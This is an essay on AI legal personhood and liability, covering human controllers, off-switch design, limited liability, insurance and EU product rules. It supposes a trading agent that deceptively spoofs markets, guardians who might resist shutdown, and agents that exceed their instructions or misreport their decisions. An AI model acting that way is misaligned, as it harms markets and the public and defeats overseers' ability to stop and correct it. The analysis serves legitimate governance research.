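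*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents duties without rights. The law would treat an agent as a "legal actor", so a court could attribute an act to the agent itself and decide whether the act broke a duty. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe is director of research, argues that some such status is necessary because no law currently applies to AI agents, so telling one to follow the law is like telling a cow to follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that an agent is only a tool by arguing that if a knife could perceive an imminent murder and retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

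The people who develop, deploy or use an AI agent would have duties of their own, and O'Keefe and colleagues sketch several options. A developer might have to take reasonable care that an agent follows the law. Someone who deploys a lawless agent might be liable even without fault, while a user might be liable only for knowingly using one. A legislature could also make it an offence to knowingly possess a lawless agent.

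Baeyaert's model of limited recognition in fields such as finance depends on each field's rules to identify the humans who remain liable.

New Zealand's arrangement for the Whanganui River offers one model. Two people jointly hold an office, Te Pou Tupua, that acts in the river's name. The Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one and the Crown nominates the other. A similar statute for AI could let the owner choose one guardian and the regulator choose the second, so that the owner never had sole control. But the river's guardians must act in the river's interests, and a guardian with the same duty to an AI person might feel bound to resist a shutdown. A legislature that copied the arrangement would therefore have to require the guardians to put their duty to the public first.

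Applied to Tern's agent, the five arrangements would work roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the agent? | Who must explain the trades? | Who faces punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding company | The human being who controls the holding company | The operating company, from its logs | Both companies; the human being only for personal fault or if a court looks behind the companies |
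| Control by a natural person | The registered controller | The controller, with records a court can read | The controller, if the statute creates an offence that fits |
| Duties without rights | The agent should refuse; otherwise whoever deployed or uses it | The developer for its design, the others for its use | Anyone who broke a duty about the agent |
| Recognition in finance only | Whoever the financial rules make responsible | The firm and its responsible staff | Human actors, under the financial rules |
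| Guardians | Either guardian, if the statute allows one to act alone | Both guardians | The guardians, but only for failing in their own duties |

### Stopping it at night

A human controller cannot stop an agent while asleep. Brensing's model includes automated monitoring, which could suspend the agent before anyone woke up. But honest traders also cancel orders often, so the software would have to distinguish ordinary cancellations from deceptive ones. If the monitor is too sensitive, the controller will get false alarms every night and may start to ignore them.

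Brensing's structure also discourages the controller from using shutdown. Brensing lists "arbitrary shutdown" among the human abuses that the structure should discourage, and expects a shutdown without a public explanation to bring reputational damage and legal exposure. That may protect a well-run business from an erratic owner, but a controller who has seen only a strange pattern of orders needs to be free to stop first and explain later. The operating company must also spend half its net profits on research, legal work and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. The human controller would therefore supervise a business that helps fund a campaign for its own legal status. Brensing is open about this, and presents the structure as a basis for cooperation between humans and AI systems more than as a way of keeping control.

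O'Keefe and colleagues aim to prevent the first unlawful order without requiring anyone to be awake. Their critics doubt that this is possible. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that systems trained by deep learning are not code in the usual sense, and that nobody can reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. This objection partly misreads O'Keefe and colleagues, who reject the older idea of translating statutes into code and rely on current models' ability to read and reason about ordinary legal texts. But a model that understands the ban on spoofing may still break it when doing so is profitable, and training can make obedience likely without guaranteeing it.

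They would therefore test agents before deployment in some high-stakes settings. They are most confident about testing agents that work for the government and remain uncertain about what to require of private firms, so Tern's agent might start work untested under their proposal. Finance has another safeguard, because American securities rules require brokers with market access to run automated checks on orders before they reach an exchange. These checks apply whatever the trader's legal status, although they are better at catching oversized orders than dishonest ones.

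### Explaining the trades

The exchange's records would show every order and cancellation, but a court would still have to decide whether the agent had intended to cancel. O'Keefe and colleagues think that a court could treat an intention as a plan or disposition to bring something about, whether or not the agent has any experiences. The court could also infer intention from outward signs, as courts already do with people. Three hundred large orders, each withdrawn just after the agent bought on the other side of the market, would be strong evidence that it had intended to cancel them.

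It may be harder to establish which agent acted. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that AI agents can swarm, split, copy themselves and vanish, so the copy that placed the orders at 2:10 may no longer exist by morning. The paper proposes the "A-corp", a legal person with human owners and secure records that attribute the acts of many short-lived agents to one lasting entity. The regulator would then know which business to investigate, but would still have to work out which human being in that business made the important decisions.

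An agent's account of its own decisions may be unreliable, so a rule that courts must be able to read those decisions should also require the controller to explain their own choices. The controller should have to say why the agent had access to the market, what the agent's limits were, who tested those limits, and what the controller did after the first alert. A human being can answer these questions truthfully without knowing what went on inside the model, and would have no excuse for being unable to.

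### Punishing someone

Brensing writes of "ultimate human liability", but under the proposal the holding company is liable, and the human being behind it is a separate legal person. To the objection that this person may stay insulated, Brensing replies that European courts can pierce the corporate veil, setting limited liability aside when people use a company to evade their obligations. However, courts rarely do this, and it makes owners pay without establishing that anyone committed an offence. A controller who slept through the spoofing did not intend it, so a prosecutor who had to prove intent would probably fail.

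A statute could avoid this problem by punishing the controller for poor supervision instead of for the agent's act. Tern's controller would then be guilty of letting an agent trade all night without a working alarm, even if no one could prove what the agent intended. The duties that O'Keefe and colleagues propose are similar, since each concerns what a human being did about the agent. They also cover the developer, who may be the only one able to fix the fault. But if duties are spread among four groups, each may blame the others. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it can be hard to detect what an agent did and to prove who caused it, which is one reason they don't want to rely on punishment after the event.

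Baeyaert shares the European Economic and Social Committee's worry that developers would take less care if they could shift blame to the AI. Keeping liability with "human actors" is right, but a regulator needs to know which ones. If the statute doesn't specify this, Tern, the developer and the firm that supplied the market data could argue for years over which of them was responsible.

A legislature could impose these supervisory duties on human beings now, without making the agent a legal person. That helps opponents of personhood, because accountability then does not require a new kind of person. Supporters can reply that a legislature could grant personhood and keep every one of these duties, which removes an objection to granting it. In both cases, the duties are useful only if the human being who bears them is really in charge of the agent.

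### Controllers in name only

In December 2009, Thai authorities seized a cargo plane carrying about 35 tonnes of weapons from North Korea. The company that had chartered it, SP Trading, was registered in New Zealand, and its only director worked at a Burger King in Auckland. She was a nominee director, somebody who holds the position on paper while other people make the decisions. New Zealand later required every company to have a director who lives there, or who lives in Australia and is a director of a company there. This rule gives the authorities somebody to question, but it would not have stopped SP Trading, whose director already lived in Auckland.

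An AI person would make nominees even more useful. A nominee normally takes instructions from another human being, whom a determined investigator may find. An AI person's nominee might take instructions only from software, and could then truthfully say that no other human being was in charge. One nominee could also lend their name to hundreds of AI persons for a small fee from each.

An honest controller can also be powerless. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot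 disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

Criminal law can have the same effect. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Someone who watches a trading agent every night for a year will have the same tendency.

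Brensing also argues that, under current law, human beings remain responsible in an increasingly "formal" sense as AI systems act more independently, without making the decisions. Brensing concludes that the law may need a new category. The same observation also supports a different conclusion, that the law should not let an agent act more independently than a human being can supervise. The choice depends on how much society would lose by slowing the agents down. The loss is probably small for an agent that trades gas, but it could be much larger for one that balances an electricity grid, where a pause is itself dangerous.

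### Who really owns the company?

To find a nominee, the authorities first have to know who owns or controls a company. In the United States this has become harder. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury which individuals owned at least a quarter of the company or exercised substantial control over it. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but they no longer had to name American owners. Delaware doesn't ask for the owners' names when somebody forms an LLC.

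LoPucki fears that people would use companies run by algorithms to escape responsibility. Brensing cites the 2021 Act and European rules on ownership and on AI as a partial answer. The 2025 exemption removed most of that safeguard for companies formed in America. The European Union still requires companies to report their owners, but its highest court ruled in 2022 against opening the registers to the general public, so a journalist or victim may have to show a legitimate interest. Britain keeps its register public and began requiring company directors to verify their identity in November 2025.

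Even an accurate register of owners would omit much of what a regulator needs. It would record that a real person held all the shares in Tern, but not whether that person could log in to the trading system. The Treasury's old test of "substantial control" would have missed this too, because a passive owner could have answered truthfully. A register of AI persons should name the human controller and list every other AI person that the same controller supervises. That list would reveal any nominee appointed to supervise hundreds of AI persons. A legislature could then cap the number per controller, as some countries do with board seats.

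### What would make control real

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, after a faulty software update sent millions of unintended orders to the market. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm. Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When employees tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly. The software was far simpler than an AI agent, and the people responsible were at work and had the authority to switch it off.

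A human controller needs authority, usable information, enough time, and a reliable way to intervene, but Knight's staff had only the authority.

The controller's authority has to hold against the owner as well as the agent. If the controller is an employee, the owner could dismiss them for halting a profitable strategy, so the statute should forbid such dismissals. It should also let the controller stop the agent on suspicion, without first gathering proof.

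Information has to reach the controller in a form that prompts action. Company law already requires some of this. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which Blycha and colleagues cite, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in the business. By analogy, the directors of a firm whose main business is an AI trader would risk liability if they received no reports on what it does. Blycha and colleagues go further, arguing that directors should know even about agents that staff use without permission, and that published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions make such harm foreseeable. If courts agree, a nominee who never checks on the AI will have difficulty using ignorance as a defence.

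Time is the hardest to provide, because the agent can act thousands of times while a human being reads one message. The law can require the agent to wait. Tern could limit how many large orders the agent may cancel in a minute. At the limit, trading should pause automatically and stay paused until a human being responds. For agents that cannot safely pause, such as one that runs a power grid, the firm would need someone on duty around the clock and a simpler backup system ready to take over.

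The means of intervening should be something the agent can't reach, such as broker and hosting credentials it has never held. Off-switch drills should also test the controller, with an inspector calling at 3 a.m. to ask for a halt within five minutes. A nominee would probably fail, and so would an honest controller whose employer had never explained how to stop the agent.

The result of such a test should also affect who gets punished. If Tern's controller received a clear alert at 2:12 and went back to sleep, the controller should answer for what the agent did over the next two hours. If no alert came because Tern had not paid for one, the blame belongs to the directors, who hired someone to supervise the agent when nobody could have done so. And if the developer knew from its own tests that the model tended to spoof, and sold it to trading firms without telling them, punishing anyone at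 Tern would not fix the model at the other firms that had bought it.

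## Would limited liability for AI persons leave victims unpaid?

Punishing a careless controller does not compensate the victim. Compensation has to come from someone's assets, and legal personhood would change whose assets a victim can claim. An AI person would own its property separately from its owner. If the owner also had limited liability, a victim could collect damages from all of the AI person's assets but none of the owner's. An AI person with too few assets to pay the damages a court awarded would be judgment-proof.

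The case against limited liability for AI persons is mainly about harm to people who never chose to deal with them. People who do choose to deal with an AI person can partly protect themselves. A bank can charge it more interest or ask its owner for a guarantee, and a customer who knows the risks can buy elsewhere. But someone whose drinking water it contaminates had no chance to bargain beforehand.

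### Why a poor defendant takes less care

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how people behave when they have too few assets to pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether a court awards $30,000 or $100,000, so the extra $70,000 gives them no more reason to be careful. They will spend too little on safety and may take up activities too dangerous to be worthwhile. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

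Suppose an AI agent runs a company that sprays crops with drones. Each year the company has a 1 percent chance of contaminating a town's water and causing $10 million in damage, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. For $40,000 a year, the company could have a second system check every flight plan against a map of water sources. This would halve the chance of an accident and reduce the expected harm by $50,000 a year, so the check is worth buying.

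An owner with only $1 million at stake would not buy the $40,000 check, because cutting the chance of losing that sum from 1 percent to 0.5 percent saves the owner only $5,000 on average. The owner would need at least $8 million at stake for the saving to cover the cost.

These figures assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, so buying the check would remove the owner's whole expected liability instead of half of it. The owner would then need only $4 million at stake for the check to be worth buying. Shavell proves that, in general, negligence gives poor defendants a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. But a negligence rule works only if courts can tell whether the company took proper care, which may be hard when that care consists of testing and supervising an AI agent.

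Some evidence suggests that real companies behave this way. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies stronger protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions by those subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 percent compared with others, apparently because they invested less in pollution controls, not because they produced more. The increase was much smaller than the collapse in the drone example. Companies have reasons to be careful besides the fear of paying damages, because factories face inspectors and managers care about their reputation. An AI-run company with no staff and no known brand might have fewer such reasons.

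The most obvious remedy is a minimum amount of capital, which Delaware's draft would require of each AIC. A minimum of $8 million would give the drone company a reason to buy the check, but it would also exclude worthwhile businesses. With the check, the activity costs $90,000 a year in precautions and expected harm, so an operator who could earn $200,000 a year from it should be allowed to operate, but may not have $8 million. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that, for this reason, the best minimum is always lower than the full harm.

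### Splitting the business into eight

An owner can also satisfy a capital requirement and still avoid its effect. Suppose the drone company has $8 million in capital, and its owner divides the money and the drones equally among eight new companies. The total capital is the same, and so is the 1 percent chance that one of the drones will contaminate a town's water. But the victims can now reach only the $1 million held by the company whose drone caused the accident.

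| Arrangement | Money an accident can reach | Owner's yearly saving from the $40,000 check | Would the owner buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner liable for the full $10 million | $10 million | $50,000 | Yes |
| One company with $1 million | $1 million | $5,000 | No |
| One company with $8 million | $8 million | $40,000 | Just worth it |
| Eight companies with $1 million each | $1 million | $5,000 | No |
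| Eight companies liable for one another | $8 million | $40,000 | Just worth it |

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this problem in a November 2026 paper, which Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises. Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of separate assets and limited liability, and asks when this is compatible with an efficient level of care. He assumes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business into as many as it likes. Capital requirements that apply to each entity then become ineffective. The owner doesn't have to split the business very far, because even entities that combine a few units of activity keep most of their protection from liability. For example, four drone companies with $2 million each would raise the owner's saving from the check only to $10,000.

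Even if software is free to copy, a legislature can make each new legal person expensive to create by charging a fee, examining it or requiring a separate licence. These measures would slow down splitting into many legal persons, but they would also burden an honest owner who wanted only one company.

New York taxi owners used the same tactic long before AI. In the New York Supreme Court's *Teller v Clear Service Co* (1958), the people behind one fleet had split it among 150 companies with two cabs each. The best-known case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966). A cab owned by Seon Cab Corporation had run down and severely injured John Walkovszky. William Carlton held shares in Seon and nine other companies, each with two cabs and, it seemed, only the $10,000 of insurance per cab that the law required. Walkovszky sued the companies and Carlton personally, alleging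 that the ten companies shared finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages.

The court refused to pierce the corporate veil and hold Carlton personally liable. Judge Stanley Fuld wrote that a shareholder is not liable merely because a company's assets and compulsory insurance are too small. Otherwise, he reasoned, thousands of drivers who each owned a single cab through a company would be liable too. If the required insurance was inadequate, he wrote, "the remedy lies not with the courts but with the Legislature". Walkovszky could amend his complaint, but he would have to show that Carlton was really doing business as an individual, for example by moving his own money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him.

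Judge Kenneth Keating dissented, arguing that the owners had deliberately left the companies with too little capital and taken out their income to avoid paying for accidents that were bound to happen. In his view, the legislature had set the minimum insurance requirement for people who could afford no more, and had not meant to protect owners whose profits would have paid for better insurance. Keating cited a California case in which a girl drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that ran the pool had never had any substantial assets, and the court held one of its organisers personally liable.

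Keating's view is fairer to the victim, but Fuld was right that judges are badly placed to decide how much capital a taxi company needs. A ruling after the accident also gives owners little guidance beforehand. An owner who never mixes the money of eight drone companies could reasonably expect to win under *Walkovszky*, and so would have no reason to buy the safety check.

Fuld left open the possibility that the ten companies could be liable for one another's debts, even though Carlton was not, if they were really parts of one larger business. Zucca recommends making this a general rule for AI entities, by adding up liability across all those under common control. In the drone example, accident victims could then claim against all $8 million, and the owner would gain nothing by splitting the business. Legislators would not have to decide what counts as misuse of a company, but they would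 have to find out who controls each one, since an owner could put the eight companies in the names of eight friends.

LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, would go further and make whoever controls a company liable for the harm it wrongfully causes, if the company does business in the United States. Victims could then collect from the owner's other wealth, and anyone who left such a judgment unpaid could no longer do business in the country. LoPucki rejects an earlier proposal to make shareholders pay in proportion to their holdings, because a victim might have to bring thousands of lawsuits. That objection does not apply to an AI person with a single owner.

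LoPucki's test might fit AI-run companies less well because it depends on actual control rather than the capacity to control. An owner who leaves every decision to the agent could argue that they had no control. For AI persons, a legislature should therefore hold owners liable if they had the power to intervene, whether or not they used it. Otherwise, owners could reduce their liability by supervising less.

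### One defect in every company

Pooling an owner's capital doesn't help much if all eight companies fail on the same day. Suppose they run on the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that a defect makes it misread the maps. If that happened, all eight fleets would spray reservoirs, each causing $10 million in damage. The companies have $8 million between them to pay for $80 million of harm, so victims would receive 10 percent of their losses.

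The owner would lose everything in such a disaster, but still has too little at stake. Halving the chance of the defect would prevent $400,000 of expected harm a year but save the owner only $40,000. If the eight companies had eight unrelated owners, each owner would save only $5,000, and it might be that none of them could fix the model.

Zucca argues that when a defect is shared, the developer's incentive is the decisive one, because the developer could fix the defect. Under current liability rules, Zucca says, the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. Zucca compares the developer to a lender that securitizes its loans, packaging them and selling them to investors, and so has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay. Victims are like the investors with senior claims, who lose money only after the losses have used up everyone else's stake. Unlike those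 investors, who can demand payment for the risk, victims never agreed to take it.

Regulators commonly require whoever sets up a securitization to keep at least 5 percent of the risk. If the developer in the drone example bore 5 percent of the $80 million loss, its share would be $4 million, and halving the chance of the defect would save it $20,000 a year. It would therefore refuse to spend $40,000 on a test that prevented $400,000 of expected harm. Zucca concludes that the developer would take efficient care only if it bore nearly all of the loss that the companies using the model cannot pay, or about $72 million here. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, it would have to bear the full $80 million. Its share can presumably be smaller when customers can see that a model is safer because they will pay more for it, which gives the developer a reason to protect their $8 million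 too.

Zucca also criticises solvency-based capital rules. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, a 99.5 percent standard. If the shared defect had a 0.4 percent chance of occurring each year, such a rule could require no capital for it, although the expected harm would be $320,000 a year. A developer or owner that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $160,000 a year but would still have to hold the same amount of capital. Zucca therefore recommends judging capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether they keep firms solvent.

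The other recommendation is to make developers liable for harm caused by defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for it. This is the most promising remedy for shared failures, because one developer can prevent the same accident at thousands of companies. How well it works would depend on what counts as a defect. If the drone company had ignored a warning not to use the model near reservoirs, making the developer pay would leave the company with little reason to heed the next warning. Developers can run out of money too. A small firm that releases a model for anyone to download may have less capital than the businesses that use it, and a large firm could try to put a risky model into a subsidiary. Zucca's capital requirement is meant to deal with this, but regulators would have to apply it to the developer's whole corporate group to prevent the splitting that defeats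 capital rules for AI persons.

### Insurance and compensation funds

A company with few assets rarely has a good reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. Without the safety check, a fair premium for $10 million of cover would be $100,000 a year. If the owner had $1 million at stake, $90,000 of that premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

A legislature could make the insurance compulsory, but the effect on safety would depend on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can confirm that the second system checks every flight plan, it can cut the premium from $100,000 to $50,000, and the owner will spend $40,000 to get the discount. If it cannot, the premium stays the same whatever the owner does. Shavell shows that a fully insured company would then take no care, which is worse for safety than leaving it uninsured with some assets to lose.

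Insurers can probably verify only some of the precautions that AI companies take. They could confirm from the logs that a second system is running, but would find it harder to judge how well somebody tested the agent. The owner might also replace the model the day after buying the policy. One criterion for an insurable risk in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) is that somebody can assess the likelihood and severity of a loss. The paper also cites research on how cyber insurers have become de facto regulators by turning disputed risks into standards that their customers must meet. If insurers did the same for AI, they would help a state with few AI inspectors. But an insurer has little reason to prevent damage above the policy's limit, because it doesn't pay for that damage. In *Walkovszky* the limit was $10,000, and raising it was a job for the legislature.

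Shared defects are a more serious problem for insurers because they prevent insurers from pooling risk. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 AI persons, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $10 million in damage, and charges each one $100,000 a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer collects $100 million a year, pays for about ten accidents and almost never pays for more than 20. If a single defect causes all of them, the insurer pays nothing in most years, but in about one year in 100 it owes $10 billion, which equals 100 years of premiums.

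The insurance industry has given a similar warning. Kevin Kalinich, a senior executive at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's AI agent, but not a supplier's failure that caused a thousand losses at once (Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*). AIG, one of the largest American insurers, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though it had no immediate plans to do so. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, insurers also pointed to individual lawsuits, such as a claim against Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated summary, though by Kalinich's estimate the industry could afford a claim of that size.

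*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It expects private insurance to work for most businesses that build on or use other companies' models, as long as insurers limit or exclude some losses, but considers catastrophes caused by the most advanced agents "all but uninsurable" in ordinary private markets. The exclusions would keep insurers solvent but would again leave victims to bear the excluded losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns against a broad insurance requirement that covers many small accidents but omits catastrophes, because companies' incentives to take care are most distorted for catastrophic risks.

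The Washington think tank CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal scheme for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 (*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Under that law, each nuclear plant operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. The law also caps what the industry must pay. A similar scheme would get money to victims of a defect shared by many AI systems. However, a cap on developers' contributions would weaken their incentive to prevent harm, just as limited liability does, unless the government charged riskier developers more or ordered precautions directly.

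A compensation fund could cover smaller losses. In 1958 New York made car insurers set one up for people injured by at-fault drivers who could not pay. The *Michigan Law Review* note *Insurance* explains that victims first had to win a judgment against the driver and then ask a court to order payment. For AI persons, winning a judgment should be optional, since the company may have dissolved by the time of the trial and lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites a 2002 study which found that American accident victims received only 42 percent of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers.

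However, a fund would pay victims without making anyone more careful. If every AI person paid the same levy, careful owners would subsidise careless ones. Charging developers by how often their models caused claims would be better, but it would work poorly for rare disasters because most developers would have no claims record before one happened.

### Is a small defendant better than none?

Defenders of limited personhood answer that victims may otherwise have nobody to sue. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish between a defendant who cannot pay and a "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court. Short-lived AI agents could easily disappear in this sense.

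Arbel, Goldstein and Salib designed the A-corp in *How to Count AIs*, a company that acts through AI agents, partly to keep victims from going unpaid. The names of its human owners would be public. Anything an AI did under the company's digital certificate would legally be the company's own act, so the company could not escape liability by arguing that the AI had exceeded its authority. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that the company's money and computing power would be registered in its name, so a court could seize them. A court would have no comparable way to recover money from anonymous copies of an AI.

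Arbel, Goldstein and Salib favour limited liability for the owners. They point out that it "does not mean no liability", since owners can lose their whole investment. Under existing doctrines such as veil piercing, many owners who could have prevented the harm would also be personally liable. They see little deterrent value in making owners pay for harm that the owners could not have prevented. They also hope that limited liability will persuade people to register their agents voluntarily.

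Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's argument about deterrence is weaker than it looks. Even an owner who cannot control what an agent does day to day can decide whether to run a dangerous business at all, and will run too many such businesses if somebody else bears most of the losses. They also expect the AI agents to take care themselves, because an agent needs its company's money and computing power to achieve its goals. But an agent whose company has $1 million can lose no more than the owner can, so it would reject the drone check for the same reason. The agent might be more careful if it valued the company's survival more than the company's assets, but this would matter less if a copy of the agent could start again in a new company the next day.

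Whether victims would gain from AI personhood depends on what would have happened without it. For example, an AI person with $1 million that causes a $10 million injury can pay only $1 million. That is $1 million more than victims would get if the agent were otherwise untraceable, but $9 million less than they would get if a wealthy company had operated it in its own name. With these figures, victims as a group gain only if more than nine in ten such accidents would otherwise have had no defendant. Personhood compares more favorably if the wealthy company would have put the agent into an ordinary subsidiary with limited liability anyway.

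*From Slaves to Synths?* objects that company law already struggles with owners who take risks at other people's expense, and that limited liability for AI persons would make the problem worse. The defenders' strongest argument, that victims would have someone to sue, does not depend on limited liability. A legislature could require owners to register their agents and still make them pay whatever the AI person cannot. Owners would then have less reason to register, so registration would have to be compulsory. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib themselves doubt that voluntary adoption will be enough.

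They are willing to widen veil piercing, or even abolish limited liability for A-corps, if experience shows a need for it. This is sensible for common accidents, but experience with rare ones comes too late to be much use. A disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 90 percent chance of not happening during a ten-year trial, and legislators might take ten years without one as proof that the owners had enough at stake.

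## How would AI personhood fit with the liability laws that already apply?

A hotel pays a company called Lido to look after its swimming pool. Lido uses an AI agent, built on another firm's model, to control the pumps that add chlorine and acid. One morning the water stops circulating and an alarm shuts the pumps off. The agent mistakes the alarm for a sensor fault, clears it and restarts the pumps. The chemicals collect in the still pipe and react, and when the flow returns, a guest in the pool breathes in chlorine gas. She has lasting lung damage, and a court values her losses at $2 million.

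No AI system is a legal person today, so someone harmed by an AI system can sue only human beings and organisations. Whether AI personhood would help the injured person depends largely on what happens to the claims they already have.

### Who is liable today

Her most obvious claim is for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, because Lido had turned off a setting that made the agent ask a technician before clearing an alarm. Banteka (2021) writes in *Artificially Intelligent Persons* that when an artificial entity injures somebody, American courts look for people who could reasonably have foreseen the harm and were in a position to prevent it, or who meant to cause it. Lido fits the first description. Banteka expects such cases to get harder as AI systems behave in ways that neither designers nor users foresaw, and as several independent developers contribute to one system.

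Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes, in principle without proof of negligence. A model that tends to clear alarms it can't interpret may well be defective. But American courts have not settled whether software is a product, and their tests for defective design are often close to a negligence test.

Contract law matters more to the businesses than to the guest. The hotel can sue Lido for failing to keep the pool safe, and Lido can try to recover from the developer, whose terms of service probably limit what it owes. Contract law also binds companies to agreements their software makes. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed it.

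The real gap in existing law is in agency law. If a human technician had carelessly cleared the alarm, Lido would have to pay even if it had trained and supervised the technician well, because employers are liable for their employees' mistakes at work. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of its user rather than as an agent, and an instrument cannot be negligent. The guest therefore has to prove that Lido itself was careless or that the product was defective. If Lido had left the approval setting on and a technician had reasonably trusted the AI agent's explanation, the guest might lose against Lido. A legislature could close this gap by making companies liable for their AI agents as they are for employees, without making the agents legal persons.

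### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver. A chatbot on the site said that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

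The small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, has become a standard citation on whether a company can disclaim responsibility for its AI. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt won $812.02, including interest and fees.

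The ruling is a weak precedent. Small-claims rulings do not bind higher courts, and Rivers rejected an argument that Air Canada had barely made. He also had no reason to consider what would follow if a chatbot were a legal person.

Personhood alone might not have helped Air Canada. Its call centre staff are legal persons, and the airline is generally liable for what they tell customers. But an AI agent with its own company would look more like an independent contractor than an employee, and businesses are usually not liable for a contractor's negligence, except in especially dangerous work. Lido could hire an AI person to run the pumps and tell the guest to sue the contractor. If a legislature didn't address this point, it could unintentionally protect Lido from liability.

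### The European Union's new rules

The guest would have a stronger claim in Europe, and an even stronger one from next week. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May.

The directive counts software as a product, so whoever develops it is a manufacturer. If Lido built the developer's model into its own control system, Lido would be the manufacturer of the system and the developer the manufacturer of a component. Both could be jointly and severally liable, so the guest could claim the full amount from either, and they would divide the cost between themselves afterwards. A developer cannot avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect, if the update was within its control.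 Judges must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

The guest still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court must order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If a defendant withholds it, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that they are likely. Defendants may rebut these presumptions. They also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and developers of new models will presumably rely on this defence often.

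Under Article 13, the most important provision for AI personhood, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. An AI person would presumably be a third party, so the developer would still owe the guest the whole $2 million. Under Article 15, national law may not limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A member state could therefore create AI persons, but it could not use them to relieve manufacturers of liability for defective products.

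A developer might reply that an agent is no longer a product once it becomes a legal person. That argument would have some force if a legislature gave personhood to the software itself. It is much weaker if, as in Delaware's draft, the legal person is a company and the agent remains software that the company uses. This is a good reason to prefer the company form.

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of non-professional data. Moffatt lost only money and would have had no claim. The guest would have no claim against the hotel either, because the hotel merely used the system.

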